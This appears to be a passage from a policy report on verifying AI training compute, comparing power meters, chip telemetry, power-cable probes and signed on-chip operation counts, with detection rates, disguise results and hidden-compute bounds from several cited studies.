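This method caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of five-minute windows. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, it caught only a third of the runs. Billing meters that record energy use every quarter of an hour would therefore be useless.

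A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means about three false alarms a day at every site. Kimpson and colleagues reduced this by adding up evidence over the day, and got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days that contained no large training run. The best disguise they found hid 13 per cent of runs for a whole day. In an experiment with a small language model, this disguise required 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result. It is unknown whether a frontier model would need as much extra computation.

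Other equipment can produce a similar rhythm. On a real A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured one caused by the chip's own power controls. Large batches of inference might also repeat regularly enough to set off an alarm. The meter can't distinguish a forbidden training run from a permitted one, which would matter at any site allowed to fine-tune models. The method also works only when the chips train in step.

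### From detecting training to measuring it

Most of the rules in force depend on how much computation a developer used, which is harder to determine than whether a chip was training. A fine-tuning job of 10²⁰ operations and a pre-training run of 10²⁶ can look alike over a 30-second period. As with billing records, chip-hours give an upper limit on operations but don't show utilisation or the number of separate runs.

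Energy use might seem to settle the matter, since every operation takes some energy:

energy = (operations × average energy per operation) + overhead

The overhead includes cooling and the power a chip draws when idle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the other terms on an A100 in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* At 16 bits, an operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied. Ignoring overhead, a megawatt-hour could therefore power between 1.6 × 10²¹ and 3.3 × 10²¹ operations. Across all the number formats they tested, the energy per operation varied by a factor of 25.

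They then calculated how much undeclared computation a perfect power meter might fail to rule out, as a share of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. The hidden work can use only the energy that the declared work might not have used and the machine time it leaves free. In the worst case the share was 1.16. It can exceed 1 because chips run faster in shorter number formats. This is a cautious upper bound, but they also constructed an actual schedule of work that hid 0.41. With much more information, including the ability to rerun the declared work under the same conditions, the inspector could reduce the bound to 0.059.

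Suppose a developer declares 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations over a period in which its chips could have performed 2 × 10²⁵. If the A100 results held for the whole site, an inspector with only the power meter couldn't rule out another 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, so the true total might be more than three times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. With the strongest checks, the hidden amount would be at most 1.2 × 10²⁴, which would bring the total to no more than 9.6 × 10²⁴, and the inspector could confirm that the developer was below the threshold. A power meter is therefore most useful for checking a total when the operator also declares its work in detail and lets the inspector repeat it.

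### Counts signed by the chip

Each chip could count its own operations, which would measure the total more directly. AI chips already contain counters that engineers use to find slow parts of a program, but users can control and reset them. O'Gara and colleagues describe secure meters that users couldn't change. A meter would keep its count in memory that survives a loss of power. That kind of memory wears out if the chip writes to it constantly, so the chip might save the count once an hour and store enough electricity to save it again if the power failed.

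To report the count, the chip would use a pair of digital keys. It would create both keys itself, keep the private one in a protected part of its circuits and give the public one to the inspector. The chip would sign each report with the private key, and the inspector would use the public key to confirm that the report came from that chip and that nobody had altered it. The inspector would also have to send a new random number for the chip to include in each report, because otherwise the operator could resubmit an old report.

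The inspector would then add up the reports. If 500 of 10,000 equally busy chips were missing from the inspector's list, the total would be 5 per cent too low even if every signature were valid. The method therefore needs a reliable register of chips, and it also needs a way to assign operations to jobs. A developer would still have to subtract recomputation and other work that the European rules exclude.

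No current rule can rely on this method. O'Gara and colleagues based their proposals on a workshop in August 2024 and listed basic problems that were still unsolved. Existing protected areas on chips have known weaknesses and weren't designed to resist an owner who can take the chip apart in private. In November 2026 Kimpson and colleagues wrote that protected ways of reading such measurements, and monitoring software that can be verified as genuine, "do not yet exist". Even once they do, chips without them will remain in use for years, and O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip has a working life of about three years.

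Winning public acceptance could be as difficult as the engineering. O'Gara and colleagues cite the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which the US National Security Agency designed to give government agencies access to private phone calls. Worries about privacy and security flaws kept it from wide use. O'Gara and colleagues suggest publishing the design of any reporting mechanism, limiting reports to what a rule requires and telling the chip's owner about every disclosure. A signed total could meet those conditions fairly easily, because it shows how much computation a chip did without revealing the code or data.

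### Choosing where to measure

The methods differ mainly in whom the inspector has to trust and how many chips one instrument can cover.

| Measurement | Who could falsify it | What it might expose | What it requires | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip telemetry | Whoever controls the machine | When and how hard each chip works | Software only | Server with eight chips |
| Probe on the power cable | Someone who can tamper with the probe | Possibly details of the model or its users | Physical access to each chip | One chip |
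| Whole-site meter | Someone who can tamper with the meter | When the site trains | One fast meter | Simulation |
| Signed operation counts | Someone who can break the chip's protection | Total work by each chip | New chip features and a register | No test in these studies |

Telemetry suits a cloud company that wants to check its customers. Because the company controls the machines, a customer can't easily change the readings, though it can disguise a job. Collecting telemetry has no measurable effect on the customer's work. More detailed profiling tools can make a job take 13 to 54 times as long, according to figures that Rahman and Tajdari cite.

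If the data centre's owner is under suspicion, telemetry isn't enough. Rahman and Tajdari say the chips would need protected readings, signed transmission and a way to prove that nobody had replaced the monitoring software. An inspector's own meter avoids most of these requirements and can also check the telemetry. When they compared a desktop chip's readings with a meter at the wall socket, each extra watt of reported power corresponded to about 0.97 extra watts at the wall during ordinary work.

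A sensitive probe can collect more than an inspector needs. Gargiulo and Kulp cite researchers who used physical signals to reconstruct a model's design and weights, or even a user's text. An inspector could reduce this risk by sampling more slowly, analysing the signal on site and keeping only the result. A whole-site meter mixes the signals of thousands of chips, which protects individual users better but makes a small training run harder to find.

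These tests used far fewer chips than a frontier training run. An eight-chip server has less than a thousandth of the chips in a cluster of 10,000. Larger clusters could be easier to monitor, because their chips pause together and exchange a lot of data. Rahman and Tajdari caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training that used several chips, even when the classifier hadn't seen the disguise. But large clusters also have failed chips, run several jobs at once and use different kinds of network, and an eight-chip server doesn't reproduce any of these conditions.

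Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training on several chips with an external meter, but they don't yet have the equipment. A more useful trial would record telemetry and site power together during a training run on thousands of chips, alongside ordinary customer work. The developer's logs would give the true number of operations, so the trial could test both whether the instruments detect training and how closely anyone can estimate that number.
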